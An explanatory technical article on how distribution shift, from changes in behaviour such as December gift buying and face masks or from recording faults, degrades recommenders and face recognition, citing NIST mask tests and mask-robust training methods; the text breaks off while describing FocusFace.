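# How changes in user behaviour and social norms degrade face recognition and recommendation systems

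## How a change in behaviour becomes a change in data

A face recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person. A recommendation system, or recommender, estimates which products, songs or videos a user will choose and orders them on the page accordingly. Developers build both by machine learning. They fit a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, to photographs or shopping records from one period, then run it on people in a later period. In between, people put on masks, grow beards or buy presents in December. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and it can raise a system's error rate even though the code hasn't changed.

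A change in behaviour reaches these systems only through their input data, which is pixels for face recognition and rows of a table for recommendation. The damage from a new habit therefore depends on which processing step it affects.

### From a photograph to a decision

A face recogniser works in a fixed series of steps. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. A second component locates keypoints such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, which the system uses to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. *Template-based Multi-Domain Face Recognition* (2024) describes this alignment as making the face invariant to rotation and scaling. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for pictures of the same person and dissimilar for pictures of different people. Finally, the system compares the embedding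 of the new photograph (the probe) with that of a stored photograph (the reference image) to produce a similarity score. In an example from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), these steps reduce a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to a single score.

NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, distinguishes two tasks. One-to-one matching compares a new photo with one reference image, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching searches a large database for the person in the photo. In both tasks, the system computes similarity scores and declares a match when a score is above a threshold that someone has chosen.

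Two error rates follow from that choice. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) define them in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* using genuine scores u, from pairs of photographs of the same person, and impostor scores v, from pairs of photographs of different people.

- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = (number of genuine scores below T) ÷ (number of genuine scores)
- False match rate: FMR(T) = (number of impostor scores at or above T) ÷ (number of impostor scores)

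If 5 of 1,000 genuine comparisons score below the threshold T, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.5%. Raising T lowers the false match rate (FMR) but raises FNMR. The consequences of each error depend on how the system is used. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST says that a false non-match on a phone is an inconvenience because the owner has to try again, while a higher FMR makes the phone less secure.

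Testers usually set T from impostor scores. They collect many of these scores, decide what FMR is tolerable, and pick the score that only that share of impostor comparisons reaches. T is therefore the (1 − FMR) quantile of the impostor scores. Ngan and colleagues set T this way so that one impostor comparison in 100,000 would pass, and they note that most working systems then keep the threshold fixed. They also count a face that the software fails to process as a low score, so a detection failure, which occurs several steps before any comparison, still raises the FNMR.

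A change in people's appearance causes errors when it shifts the scores while the threshold T stays fixed. If something in the probe photographs, such as a face mask, lowers the genuine scores, some genuine pairs that used to score above T fall below it, and FNMR rises.

### From a click to a ranking

A recommender is trained on a table in which each row describes one user being shown one item at one time. Some columns, called features, describe the user (past purchases, recent searches), the item (price, category, recent sales) and the context (the hour, the device). Another column, the label, records whether the user clicked, bought the item or did nothing. The model learns to predict the label from the features. When a user opens the page, the system predicts the probability of a click or purchase for each candidate item and sorts the items by it.

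*ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a paper by a team from the online marketplace Shopee and two Singapore universities. Its main dataset has 28 billion training rows, with 101 features for the user and 105 for the item. Some features are statistics, such as an item's average click rate over three days, and others are categories or sequences of past actions. About 11% of rows record a click, and only 0.2% record a purchase, the outcome that earns the money.

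In their setup, the model trains on every period up to the present one, T, and must predict behaviour in period T+1, whose data become available only when that period has ended. A company can shorten the periods to a day or an hour, but it can't remove the gap. On the first morning of a sale, the newest training data still come from shoppers who were paying full price.

### Two ways for data to change

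Call the inputs X and the outcome Y. For a recommender, X is the row of features and Y is whether the user buys. For a face recogniser, X is a pair of photographs and Y is whether they show the same person. How often each combination of input and outcome occurs is the joint distribution, P(X, Y), and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how often the outcome occurs for that kind of input. Either factor can change alone, or both can change together.

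Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Pictures taken in snow look different from the training pictures, but the correct label for a car is still "car". Face masks also cause covariate shift, since two photographs of the same woman still show the same person when she wears a mask.

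Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different prediction. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) linked it to circumstances that determine the right answer but are not among the inputs. In one of their examples, Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of a fashionable haircut. A program that learned from the first group to label haircuts as fashionable or not would mislabel the same photographs for the second.

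Authors disagree about the terminology. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while other writers call covariate shift "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". Limiting "concept drift" to a change in P(Y|X) is more useful to an engineer choosing a remedy, because only that kind of change makes the old answer wrong.

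Covariate shift leaves the right answers unchanged, but it can still cause errors, because the model may receive inputs of which it had very few examples in training. Conversely, a change in P(Y|X) does not necessarily harm a model. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between such a change and a model's losses "rather vague", because it depends heavily on the type of model and the exact set-up. A developer who knows which factor changed knows where to look, but can infer little about how bad the damage is.

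### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Changes can also be sudden or gradual. A sudden change happens from one moment to the next. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives the example of a turn in the weather that alters what customers do in a shop. In a gradual change, the old and new patterns overlap, so the data contain both for a while. Lu and colleagues illustrate this, using invented proportions, with mobile phone use, which shifted over two decades from calls to the camera and then to the internet. During such a shift, some people mainly make calls while others already mainly browse, and a model has to serve both.

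Recurring change brings an old pattern back, as when shoppers look for gloves every autumn and stop every spring. Specialists disagree about whether this counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for changes nobody could foresee, and calls the fact that it gets hotter every summer "just part of the concept". The dispute is partly about terminology, but it also has a practical side. If the model's inputs include the date and its training records cover several years, "gloves in November" is another kind of input with its own stable purchase rate. Without the date, the appeal of gloves seems to change twice a year for no visible reason.

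### The gift buyers

How a change in behaviour appears in the data depends heavily on what the inputs contain. Suppose an online shop has two kinds of visitor. Gift shoppers buy something on 8% of visits, and everyone else on 2%. Gift shoppers make up 10% of visitors in an ordinary month and 60% in December.

| | Ordinary month | December |
|---|---|---|
| Gift buyers, share of visitors | 10% | 60% |
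| Purchase rate of gift buyers | 8% | 8% |
| Purchase rate of other visitors | 2% | 2% |
| Overall purchase rate | 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.6% | 0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 2% = 5.6% |

The overall rate has more than doubled, and yet neither group behaves differently. Only the mix has moved.

If the shop's model instead has an input field for "buying a gift", it learns 8% for one value of the field and 2% for the other, and both figures still hold in December. P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not. This is the mildest kind of covariate shift, because every prediction remains correct.

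If only the field is removed, all visitors have the same input, and the model predicts that each will buy with a probability of 2.6%, the rate in the ordinary month. In December, 5.6% of visitors with that input buy, so the predicted rate is less than half the actual rate. In the data available to the model, P(Y|X) has changed, which is the definition of concept drift. The shoppers are the same in both versions, so whether their arrival counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on whether the data includes the field.

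*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) supports this in theory for less tidy cases, where an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. Gift buying surely does, since people buying presents also look at different products. A change in such a variable can alter P(X) and P(Y|X) at the same time, even though the relation between inputs and outcome would be stable if the variable were recorded. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every group, but a regression on the pooled data showed it falling, which is a worse error than a wrong level.

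Shops seldom record which visitors are buying gifts, but they may have hints. Suppose that 70% of gift buyers, and 5% of other visitors, enter a delivery address that is not their own. A model trained in the ordinary month would learn a purchase rate of about 5.7% for visitors with a separate address and 2.2% for the rest. In December far more visitors enter a separate address, so the model's average prediction rises to 3.7% without any change to the model. That is closer to the true 5.6% than the earlier 2.6%, but still well short. Reddy and colleagues conclude more generally that features carrying information about the hidden variable reduce the problem, even if they do not cause the outcome.

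For recommenders in particular, the effect on users depends on whether prediction errors change the order of the items. If every prediction were too low by the same factor, the order would stay the same and users would notice nothing, although any calculation that used the probability itself, such as a sales forecast, would be off. The ranking suffers when the two groups want different things. Suppose gift buyers who are shown a boxed perfume buy it 10% of the time and other shoppers 1%, while gift buyers buy batteries 1% of the time and other shoppers 4%. In the ordinary month, the overall purchase rate is 3.7% for batteries and 1.9% for perfume. In December, it is 2.2% for batteries and 6.4% for perfume, but a model without the gift field still ranks batteries first.

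### The same numbers without any change in people

A jump in the purchase rate from 2.6% to 5.6% could also come from a recording fault. If a broken tracking script failed to record 55% of the visits that ended without a purchase, the recorded rate would be 5.6% even if shoppers' behaviour had not changed.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that recorded activity can drop at a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. In one scenario, people listen less and more of them leave. In the other, the software that joins the table of users to the table of listening events fails to match some identifiers and fills the gaps with zeros, while the subscribers go on listening and are no more likely to cancel. The paper separates the two cases by distinguishing the true features,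 X, from the recorded ones, X*. A change in the subscribers alters X, while a software fault alters how X is recorded as X*.

The fault can look like concept drift. Suppose 5% of subscribers have actually stopped listening, and half of them leave, compared with 5% of everyone else. A failed join then sets the recorded activity of a random half of all subscribers to zero. Among users with a recorded activity of zero, the share who leave falls from 50% to about 9%, because most of that group still listens. Anyone watching only X* would see the same input leading to a different outcome.

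A face recognition threshold is calibrated for one kind of image, and a software update can change the kind of image the model receives. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) compares a model given aligned faces with the same model given whole images, in which strangers look more alike because they share background and framing. One network, MobileFace, needed a threshold of 0.288 with aligned faces and 0.402 with whole images to give the same false match rate. An operator who lost the alignment step and kept the old threshold would therefore accept more strangers, even if nobody's face had changed.

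A change in people's behaviour may call for retraining the model or setting a new threshold, whereas a fault in the data calls for repairing the table or the script. Retraining on faulty records would teach the model that subscribers who have stopped listening mostly stay. Distinguishing a fault from a real change requires evidence other than the feature values, such as a log of failed joins.

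## What face masks do to a face recognition system

A surgical mask causes covariate shift by hiding the mouth, the chin and usually most of the nose. Before 2020, people who faced a camera to apply for a document or pass a gate very rarely covered their faces, so most developers had little reason to prepare for masks.

A face recognition system can fail on a masked face at any step. The detector may miss the face. If it finds the face, the keypoints may be in the wrong places, which spoils the alignment. Even if the face is well aligned, the network may produce an embedding unlike that of the reference image. Finally, the similarity score may fall below a threshold set for unmasked faces.

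### Finding and aligning the face

In *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance*, Golob (2022) measured the first two steps separately. Golob used four public collections of photographs in which annotators had marked 68 landmarks, or keypoints, on each face. Software then drew masks onto copies of the photographs, and Golob ran two detectors from the software toolkit Dlib on both versions. The older detector looks for a face-like pattern in the directions of edges. The other is a neural network that works better on odd angles and partly covered faces.

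| Average over four collections | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Faces found, edge-based detector | 89.0% | 64.7% |
| Faces found, neural network detector | 98.5% | 77.8% |
| Error of 68 landmarks, edge-based detector | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Error of 68 landmarks, neural network detector | 0.115 | 0.214 |
| Error of 5 landmarks, edge-based detector | 0.060 | 0.128 |
| Error of 5 landmarks, neural network detector | 0.067 | 0.129 |

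Even the better detector missed 22% of masked faces, compared with 1.5% of unmasked ones. The drop varied between photo collections. The neural network found every unmasked face in both HELEN and AFW, but only 89% of the masked faces in HELEN and 71% in AFW. These collections contain everyday pictures, some with extreme poses, and a traveller who stands still and looks into a camera is easier to detect. The figures therefore overstate how many masked faces a passport gate would miss.

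Shop cameras are closer to Golob's conditions, since customers don't pose for them. The software company Teradata reported that its models for store cameras missed detections when people wore masks. This is a company's statement about its own product, so it supports the claim that masks make detection worse but doesn't establish by how much.

The landmark errors in the table are distances. For each landmark, Golob took the distance between the predicted and the true position and divided it by the distance between the centres of the eyes, which makes the result independent of how large the face is in the picture. With δₖ for the result at landmark k, the error for a face with n landmarks is

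error = √((δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ÷ n)

In the border photographs that NIST uses for its tests, the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart, so an error of 0.066 is about 2.5 pixels and an error of 0.171 is about 6.5 pixels.

Many of the 68 landmarks trace the jaw, lips and nose, so the software has to estimate their positions under the mask. The five-landmark version uses only the corners of the eyes and the base of the nose, but its error still doubled. Golob doesn't break the error down by landmark, but by rough calculation, misplacing the nose point by a quarter of the distance between the eyes would be enough to double the five-landmark error, even if the eye corners stayed as accurate as before.

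Misplaced landmarks lead to bad alignment. If the system places the base of the nose too low or too far to one side, it tilts or crops the face wrongly, and the recognition network receives an image whose features are slightly out of place compared with those it was trained on. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. The detector's box alone affected landmark accuracy on HELEN, where both detectors found nearly all the unmasked faces. The 68-landmark error was 0.044 inside the edge-based detector's boxes and 0.065 inside those of the neural-network detector.

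Golob left undetected faces out of the landmark averages because including them would have raised the error a great deal. The averages for masked faces therefore cover only the faces that were easier to detect, and probably understate the landmark error on masked faces in general.

### The embedding and the score

*The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (Damer, Grebe and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment on how real masks affect the scores of faces that do get through. Twenty-four people filmed themselves at home with a webcam on three days. Each day they recorded one video without a mask, one with a mask in daylight, and one with a mask and the room light on. Unmasked images from the first day served as references, and images from the other two days as probes.

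The researchers tested two academic networks, ArcFace and SphereFace, and MegaMatcher, a commercial product from Neurotechnology. Each system uses its own score scale, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row.

| Mean similarity score | Same person, unmasked probe | Same person, masked probe | Different people, unmasked probe | Different people, masked probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.666 | 0.510 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
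| SphereFace | 0.825 | 0.380 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| MegaMatcher | 110.8 | 69.5 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

Masks lowered the genuine scores towards the impostor scores, which hardly changed. The gap between the two means shrank by 63% for ArcFace, from 0.249 to 0.093, and by 38% for MegaMatcher. The genuine scores may have fallen more because two pictures of the same person resemble each other partly in the nose and mouth, which a mask covers, while pictures of different people had little resemblance to begin with.

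Damer and colleagues summarised the errors with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FNMR and FMR are equal. With masks, it rose from 0% to 4.4% for ArcFace and from 0.2% to 10.9% for SphereFace. For MegaMatcher it stayed at about 0.2%, despite the large fall in its scores. These rates exclude masked images from which a system could not extract an embedding. That happened with 4.8% of masked images for the two academic networks, which shared a detector, and 3.0% for MegaMatcher. Without masks, all the systems extracted an embedding from every image.

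MegaMatcher's unchanged error rate shows that masks can lower genuine scores without causing more errors, provided those scores start far enough above the impostor scores that the two groups still don't overlap. The researchers did not conclude that masks did the product no harm, and warned that the smaller gap might lead to errors in a larger and more difficult test.

Masks also reduced accuracy in Golob's last experiment, which used a different measure. A network trained to tell ten people apart labelled 96.6% of unmasked test images correctly, and 86.7% after software had added masks. Telling ten known people apart is much easier than checking strangers at a border, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how masks would affect a working system.

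### NIST's tests on 6.2 million photographs

NIST ran the two largest tests of the period. In July 2020, Ngan and colleagues reported on 89 one-to-one algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March without expecting NIST to test them on masked faces. In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) covered 152 algorithms, 65 of them submitted since mid-March. NIST didn't know which of those 65 were designed to handle masks.

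The photographs came from US government operations. The reference images were about 1 million portraits from applications for immigration benefits, taken in good light against a white background. The probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers at the border, taken in a hurry and sometimes badly lit. NIST's software located points on each probe face and drew a mask of uniform colour over it, varying the mask's shape, colour and height on the nose. This imitates a gate comparing a masked traveller with an older passport or visa photograph. Because the same photographs also exist without masks, any difference in the results comes from the mask.

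Every algorithm rejected more genuine pairs when the person in the probe image wore a mask. At a threshold that let 1 in 100,000 impostor comparisons pass, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the highest-coverage mask, which reached nearly to the eyes and hid around 70% of the face. NIST considered the 5% notably good given how much of the face was hidden. It judged recognition of masked faces in November 2020 to be about as accurate as the best recognition of bare faces in mid-2017.

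Other algorithms did far worse, including some that were good at recognising bare faces. In the July study, some algorithms with an FNMR below 1% on unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. In November the corresponding range for algorithms submitted since mid-March was 10% to 40%. An algorithm from Anke Investments had an FNMR of 0.6% on unmasked faces and 32% on faces with a light-blue mask of ordinary height.

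The same tables cast doubt on MegaMatcher's apparent resistance to masks. An algorithm that Neurotechnology submitted to NIST in January 2020 had an FNMR of 1.0% without masks and 34.5% with that same type of mask. It may not be the software that Damer and colleagues bought, and differences between the tests could also explain much of the contrast. NIST used photos taken hurriedly at the border and a threshold that only 1 in 100,000 impostor comparisons could pass. Damer and colleagues used 24 volunteers at their own desks, who don't provide enough difficult pairs for such a severe test.

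All of these rates describe software from 2019 and 2020, and developers have since reduced them.

### Which step failed in the NIST tests

NIST also counted how often each algorithm produced no usable template, its term for the stored form of an embedding. This happens when the software finds no face or rejects the one it finds. The figures for four algorithms, all for a wide, light-blue mask of ordinary height, show how much the causes of failure can differ.

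| Developer of the algorithm | FNMR, unmasked | FNMR, masked | Masked images without a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CyberLink | 0.6% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Ai First | 0.8% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| CTBC Bank | 1.3% | 74.5% | 78.6% |

NIST measured the last column on a separate sample of 10,000 images, which is why it can exceed the FNMR. Almost all of the failures of CTBC Bank's algorithm happened at the template stage. It made no template from more than three quarters of the masked faces, so there was nothing to compare. Ai First's algorithm made a template every time but still rejected a quarter of the genuine pairs. Deepglint's algorithm was one of the most accurate on masked faces, and about half of its few failures happened at the template stage.

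NIST points out, though, that an algorithm may produce a template even when it has located the face wrongly. Some of Ai First's failures may therefore come from bad alignment, and the test can't separate those from failures of the network itself because it treats each algorithm as a black box. The template count still helps a system's owner decide what to fix. A different detector may help if the software finds no face, but a low score between two good templates means the recognition model needs to change.

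### Nose coverage, shape and colour

Of the variations NIST tried, how much of the nose the mask covered mattered most consistently. The table shows the factor by which masks multiplied the median algorithm's FNMR.

| Upper edge of the mask | July: algorithms from before mid-March 2020 | November: algorithms submitted since then |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Ordinary height | 25 times | 20 times |
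| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

NIST tested masks worn just below the nose, which are useless against a virus, because travellers at a gate could be asked to lower their masks that far for the second or two it takes to capture a picture. With Deepglint's algorithm, this would have cut the FNMR from 2.4% to 0.8%, which is still about twice the algorithm's rate for bare faces.

Mask shape had a smaller effect. Masks that stretched across the full width of the face cover more skin than rounder, N95-type masks, and produced about twice the FNMR in the July study and about 1.5 times in November.

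Many algorithms made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones, and NIST could not explain why. It tested light blue and black in July and added red and white in November. CyberLink's algorithm had an FNMR of 13% with white masks, 14% with light blue, 16% with black and 43% with red. It failed to make a template from only 7% of the faces in red masks, so most of the extra rejections arose after that stage. An algorithm from Dahua, submitted two weeks later, stayed between 5.8% and 6.6% for all four colours and did slightly worse with light blue than with red. The effect of colour therefore seems to depend on the algorithm, and a shop that switched its staff from white masks to red ones could triple its rejections with one product and see almost no change with another.

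### Why a fixed threshold matters

A moderate fall in genuine scores can multiply the errors because FNMR depends on the lower tail of those scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose mean is 2.75 standard deviations above the threshold T, so that 0.3% of them fall below T. If masks lower every genuine score by 1.1 standard deviations, the mean is still 1.65 standard deviations above T and the typical masked traveller still passes. But 5% of genuine pairs are now rejected, almost seventeen times as many as before. Real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, but the example shows why an average score is a poor guide to the error rate.

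NIST set each threshold on unmasked pictures and kept it for masked ones, so it also had to check how masks affected false matches. When only the probe was masked, FMR fell for most algorithms, usually by less than a factor of two. An impostor gains nothing by wearing a mask in this situation, so the harm from masks is mainly inconvenience to genuine users. An operator could lower the threshold for masked probes until FMR returned to 1 in 100,000, but because FMR fell so little, this would let through only some of the wrongly rejected travellers.

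When both photographs show masked faces, the result is different and more dangerous, because most algorithms accept more impostors. NIST had in mind an airport that photographs a masked passenger at check-in and compares that picture with new ones taken on her way to the aircraft, while she is still masked. In the November study, most algorithms had an FMR 10 to 100 times higher for two masked faces than for two bare faces at the same threshold. A gate set to accept 1 impostor in 100,000 would instead accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same FMR in every combination of masked and bare faces.

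Many of the other algorithms rejected fewer genuine pairs (two photos of the same person) when both photos showed a mask than when only the probe did. An airport that tracked only false rejections would have recorded an improvement while its gates became more likely to accept the wrong person.

Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition*, enlarged the webcam collection to 48 people and tested a newer version of MegaMatcher. Its mean genuine score was 112 for two bare faces, 67 with a masked probe and 102 with masks in both pictures. The mean impostor scores in the same conditions were 1.6, 1.7 and 6.7, so different people looked more alike to the software when both wore masks. Damer and colleagues suggest that similar masks cause this, and that a change of mask between the two pictures can make the same person seem different.

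The equal error rate can hide this rise in impostor scores because it uses whichever threshold balances the two types of error in each condition. MegaMatcher's equal error rate was 1.0% with only the probe masked and 0.04% with both faces masked, but the second figure relies on a higher threshold to offset the rise. A gate with a fixed threshold can't make that adjustment and could accept more impostors, so the lower rate alone is not a good reason to collect masked reference images. ArcFace's equal error rate rose from 2.8% to 4.8% when both faces were masked.

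### A day at the gates

NIST's error rates are easier to picture as a number of people. The following hypothetical example assumes 10,000 travellers a day, each with valid documents and an unmasked passport photograph, who make one attempt each. It uses the error rates of the best algorithms, which are 0.3% without a mask and 5% with the highest-coverage mask.

| Travellers wearing masks | Calculation | False rejections per day |
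|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 × 0.3% | 30 |
| 40% | 6,000 × 0.3% + 4,000 × 5% | 18 + 200 = 218 |
| All | 10,000 × 5% | 500 |

On the mixed day, 200 of the 218 rejected travellers wear masks. The overall rejection rate of 2.2% matches neither the rate for masked travellers nor the rate for unmasked ones. Like the purchase rate in the gift-buyer example, it changes whenever the mix of the two groups changes.

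With Anke's algorithm and masks of ordinary height, the same calculation gives 62 false rejections on a day without masks, about 1,320 when 40% of people wear masks and about 3,200 when everyone does. The choice of algorithm would have mattered more than the share of people wearing masks.

Normally a rejected traveller tries again, and the second picture works because she has straightened her head or moved out of the glare. NIST warned that trying again might not help with masks, because an algorithm may systematically give low scores to a certain face in a certain mask. If so, the traveller has to remove the mask or go to an officer, who compares the faces by eye.

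### Real masks against drawn ones

NIST drew its masks so that it could put the same mask on millions of faces and change one property at a time. It noted that drawn masks leave out the imperfect fit, patterns and shadows of real ones. They also don't affect the camera, whereas a dark real mask can make automatic exposure brighten the picture until the skin around the eyes is washed out.

The webcam recordings suggest that lighting can affect the recognition of masked faces. When the volunteers in the 2020 study switched on the room light, the academic networks failed to extract an embedding from 5.8% of masked images, up from 3.8%, and ArcFace's equal error rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%. The researchers attributed this to reflections and shadows on the mask. But MegaMatcher's equal error rate fell from 0.4% to almost zero, and the study had only 24 volunteers, so the effect of light on recognition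 remains uncertain.

Damer and colleagues used NIST's method to draw masks on unmasked pictures of their 48 volunteers, then compared the results with those for pictures of the volunteers wearing their own masks. All the reference pictures showed unmasked faces.

| Equal error rate | No mask | Drawn mask on the probe | Real mask on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMatcher | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
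| ArcFace | 0.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| VGGFace | 2.4% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| SphereFace | 2.5% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

Real masks did more damage in every row, though the difference is negligible for SphereFace. But at a threshold allowing a false match rate of at most 0.1%, ArcFace rejected more genuine pairs with drawn masks (5.5%) than with real ones (4.3%). On balance, the comparison suggests that NIST's figures for a given type of mask are somewhat too favourable. However, the 5% error rate for the best algorithms is for a mask that reaches nearly to the eyes, and at ordinary height the best rate was about 2.4%. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the studies don't show which is larger at a real gate. NIST advised owners to test their own algorithm on their own pictures of people in real masks.

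The US Department of Homeland Security tested systems on 582 volunteers at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally. The median system identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, so the share it failed to identify rose from 7% to 23%. This is consistent with NIST's 5%, which is a one-to-one FNMR for the best algorithms rather than an identification failure rate for a median system. The rally result still shows how far a typical product of that year could be from the top of NIST's list.

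The rally also found differences by race. NIST had postponed analysing such differences in both of its 2020 studies until developers submitted algorithms that could handle masks better. Some groups of travellers may therefore have been rejected more often than its overall rates indicate.

### Human examiners

When an automated gate rejects a masked traveller, the officer who takes over sees the same covered face. Damer and colleagues tested how well people match masked faces, using the same volunteers' pictures. The 12 examiners developed biometric systems rather than working as border guards, and none knew the people in the photographs. Each saw two faces side by side and moved a slider from 0 (certainly different people) to 10 (certainly the same person). For every combination of masked and unmasked pictures, each examiner was to judge 40 genuine pairs and 120 impostor pairs, in random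 order.

The examiners saw the pictures in two versions, one cropped close to the face and one with a wider border that showed more of the hair. Without masks, they made no errors in either version. When the person in the probe image wore a real mask, the examiners' equal error rate was 2.6% for the close crop and 0.3% for the wide one. MegaMatcher's rate of 1.0% was between the two, and ArcFace's 2.8% was slightly above the examiners' rate for the close crop.

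The wide version would probably lose its advantage at a border. The volunteers recorded all their videos within a few weeks, so their hair looked much the same throughout, whereas a passport photograph can be years old. The close cut is therefore the fairer guide, and on it these examiners were less accurate than the commercial software. The test is too small to rank people and machines with any confidence, but it gives no reason to assume that sending masked travellers to an officer restores the accuracy lost at the gate.

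People and software also erred in the same direction. When the probe face was masked, the examiners' ratings for pairs of different people hardly changed, but their ratings for pairs of the same person fell. Several examiners said that with masks they felt surer calling two faces different than calling them the same, especially if the two people differed in age or sex.

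## How face recognition was adapted to masks

Second attempts and human examiners don't reliably make up for a mask, so developers had to change the software. Training a network to match masked and unmasked pictures of the same person requires photographs of many people both with and without masks, and no large collection of that kind existed. Research groups therefore drew masks on photographs they already had, as NIST had done for its tests.

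### Training on drawn masks

Boutros, Damer and colleagues (2021), in *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition*, started from a research collection of 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people. They used software to draw a mask on each photograph by NIST's method, with one of six combinations of shape and height and one of several colours picked at random so that the training data would include different kinds of mask. Each photograph stayed labelled with the same person's name.

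In 426,000 pictures, about 7% of the collection, the software couldn't find the facial landmarks it needed to place a mask, so the researchers left those pictures out. These were probably the harder pictures, with turned or badly lit faces, so the training data may have contained too few masked faces that are hard to recognise in practice.

The simplest way to use the copies is to retrain the whole recogniser on masked and unmasked pictures together. *FocusFace* (Neto, Boutros and colleagues, 2021) reports that most entrants in a 2021 research competition did this. The competition used real masks, worn by 47 people in front of webcams. At a threshold that let at most 1% of impostors pass, an ordinary ArcFace network rejected 6.0% of genuine pairs with a masked probe. The best of the three leading entries that Neto and colleagues considered comparable with their own method rejected 5.5%, so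 extra training data alone brought a modest gain.

### Correcting the embedding

Retraining also changes the embeddings of unmasked faces, so an operator has to recompute all its stored references. Boutros and colleagues avoided this by leaving the recogniser unchanged and adding a small four-layer network after it. This network converts the embedding of a masked face into another of the same length, which should be close to the embedding of the same person without a mask.

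Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss depends on three distances:

- d₁, between the corrected embedding of a masked face and an unmasked embedding of the same person
- d₂, between that corrected embedding and an unmasked embedding of someone else
- d₃, between the two unmasked embeddings

A standard method, the triplet loss, uses only d₁ and d₂:

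triplet loss = average of max(d₁ − d₂ + m, 0)

The loss reaches zero once the distance to the other person, d₂, exceeds the distance to the same person, d₁, by at least a fixed margin m. Training can achieve this by reducing d₁ or increasing d₂. But masks on the probe hardly affect the scores for pairs of different people, so increasing d₂ brings little benefit and may spoil distinctions the recogniser had already learned.

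The self-restrained triplet loss removes that option when different people are already far enough apart:

- if the average d₂ is smaller than the average d₃: loss = average of max(d₁ − d₂ + m, 0)
- otherwise: loss = average of max(d₁ − average d₃ + m, 0)

The added network has no influence on d₃, so under the second rule it can reduce the loss only by reducing d₁.

The paper's measurements for one recogniser, ResNet-50, show why this matters. Before any correction, the average similarity between a masked probe and an unmasked reference was 0.525 for the same person and 0.025 for different people. Two unmasked pictures of different people had an average similarity of 0.035. The distances are squared distances between embeddings of length 1, so each equals 2 − 2 × similarity, giving d₁ = 0.95, d₂ = 1.95 and d₃ = 1.93. With a margin of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the ordinary loss is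 0.95 − 1.95 + 1.5 = 0.50, and training could lower it by pushing different people still farther apart. Because d₂ already exceeds d₃, the self-restrained loss uses d₃ instead. It is 0.95 − 1.93 + 1.5 = 0.52, and only a smaller d₁ can lower it.

Boutros and colleagues tested the method on webcam recordings of 48 people wearing their own masks. The table shows the false non-match rate (FNMR) for masked probes compared with unmasked references, at thresholds that let at most 1% of impostors pass.

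| Recogniser | No correction | Corrected, ordinary triplet loss | Corrected, self-restrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet | 6.5% | 12.8% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-100 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The ordinary loss made all three recognisers worse, and did far more damage when both pictures showed masked faces and the threshold was still the one set for unmasked faces. Under those conditions, ResNet-50 accepted 96% of impostors with the ordinary loss, compared with 3.8% without any correction and 3.3% with the self-restrained loss.

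MobileFaceNet, a compact network for devices with little computing power, started with the highest error rate and improved by the most percentage points. The gains were less consistent on a second collection of 269 internet pictures of 53 people. Out of 296 genuine pairs, the correction reduced MobileFaceNet's false rejections from 50 to 37 and ResNet-100's from 20 to 16, but raised ResNet-50's from 20 to 22. The two ResNet changes are only a few pairs each, so they are weak evidence that the correction helps or harms those networks.

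### Training on matched pairs

FocusFace, Neto and colleagues' method, is designed to make the recogniser itself produce the same embedding for a face with and without a mask. During training, each photograph and its masked copy go through the same network. For each picture, the network produces 512 numbers for identity and 32 for detecting a mask.

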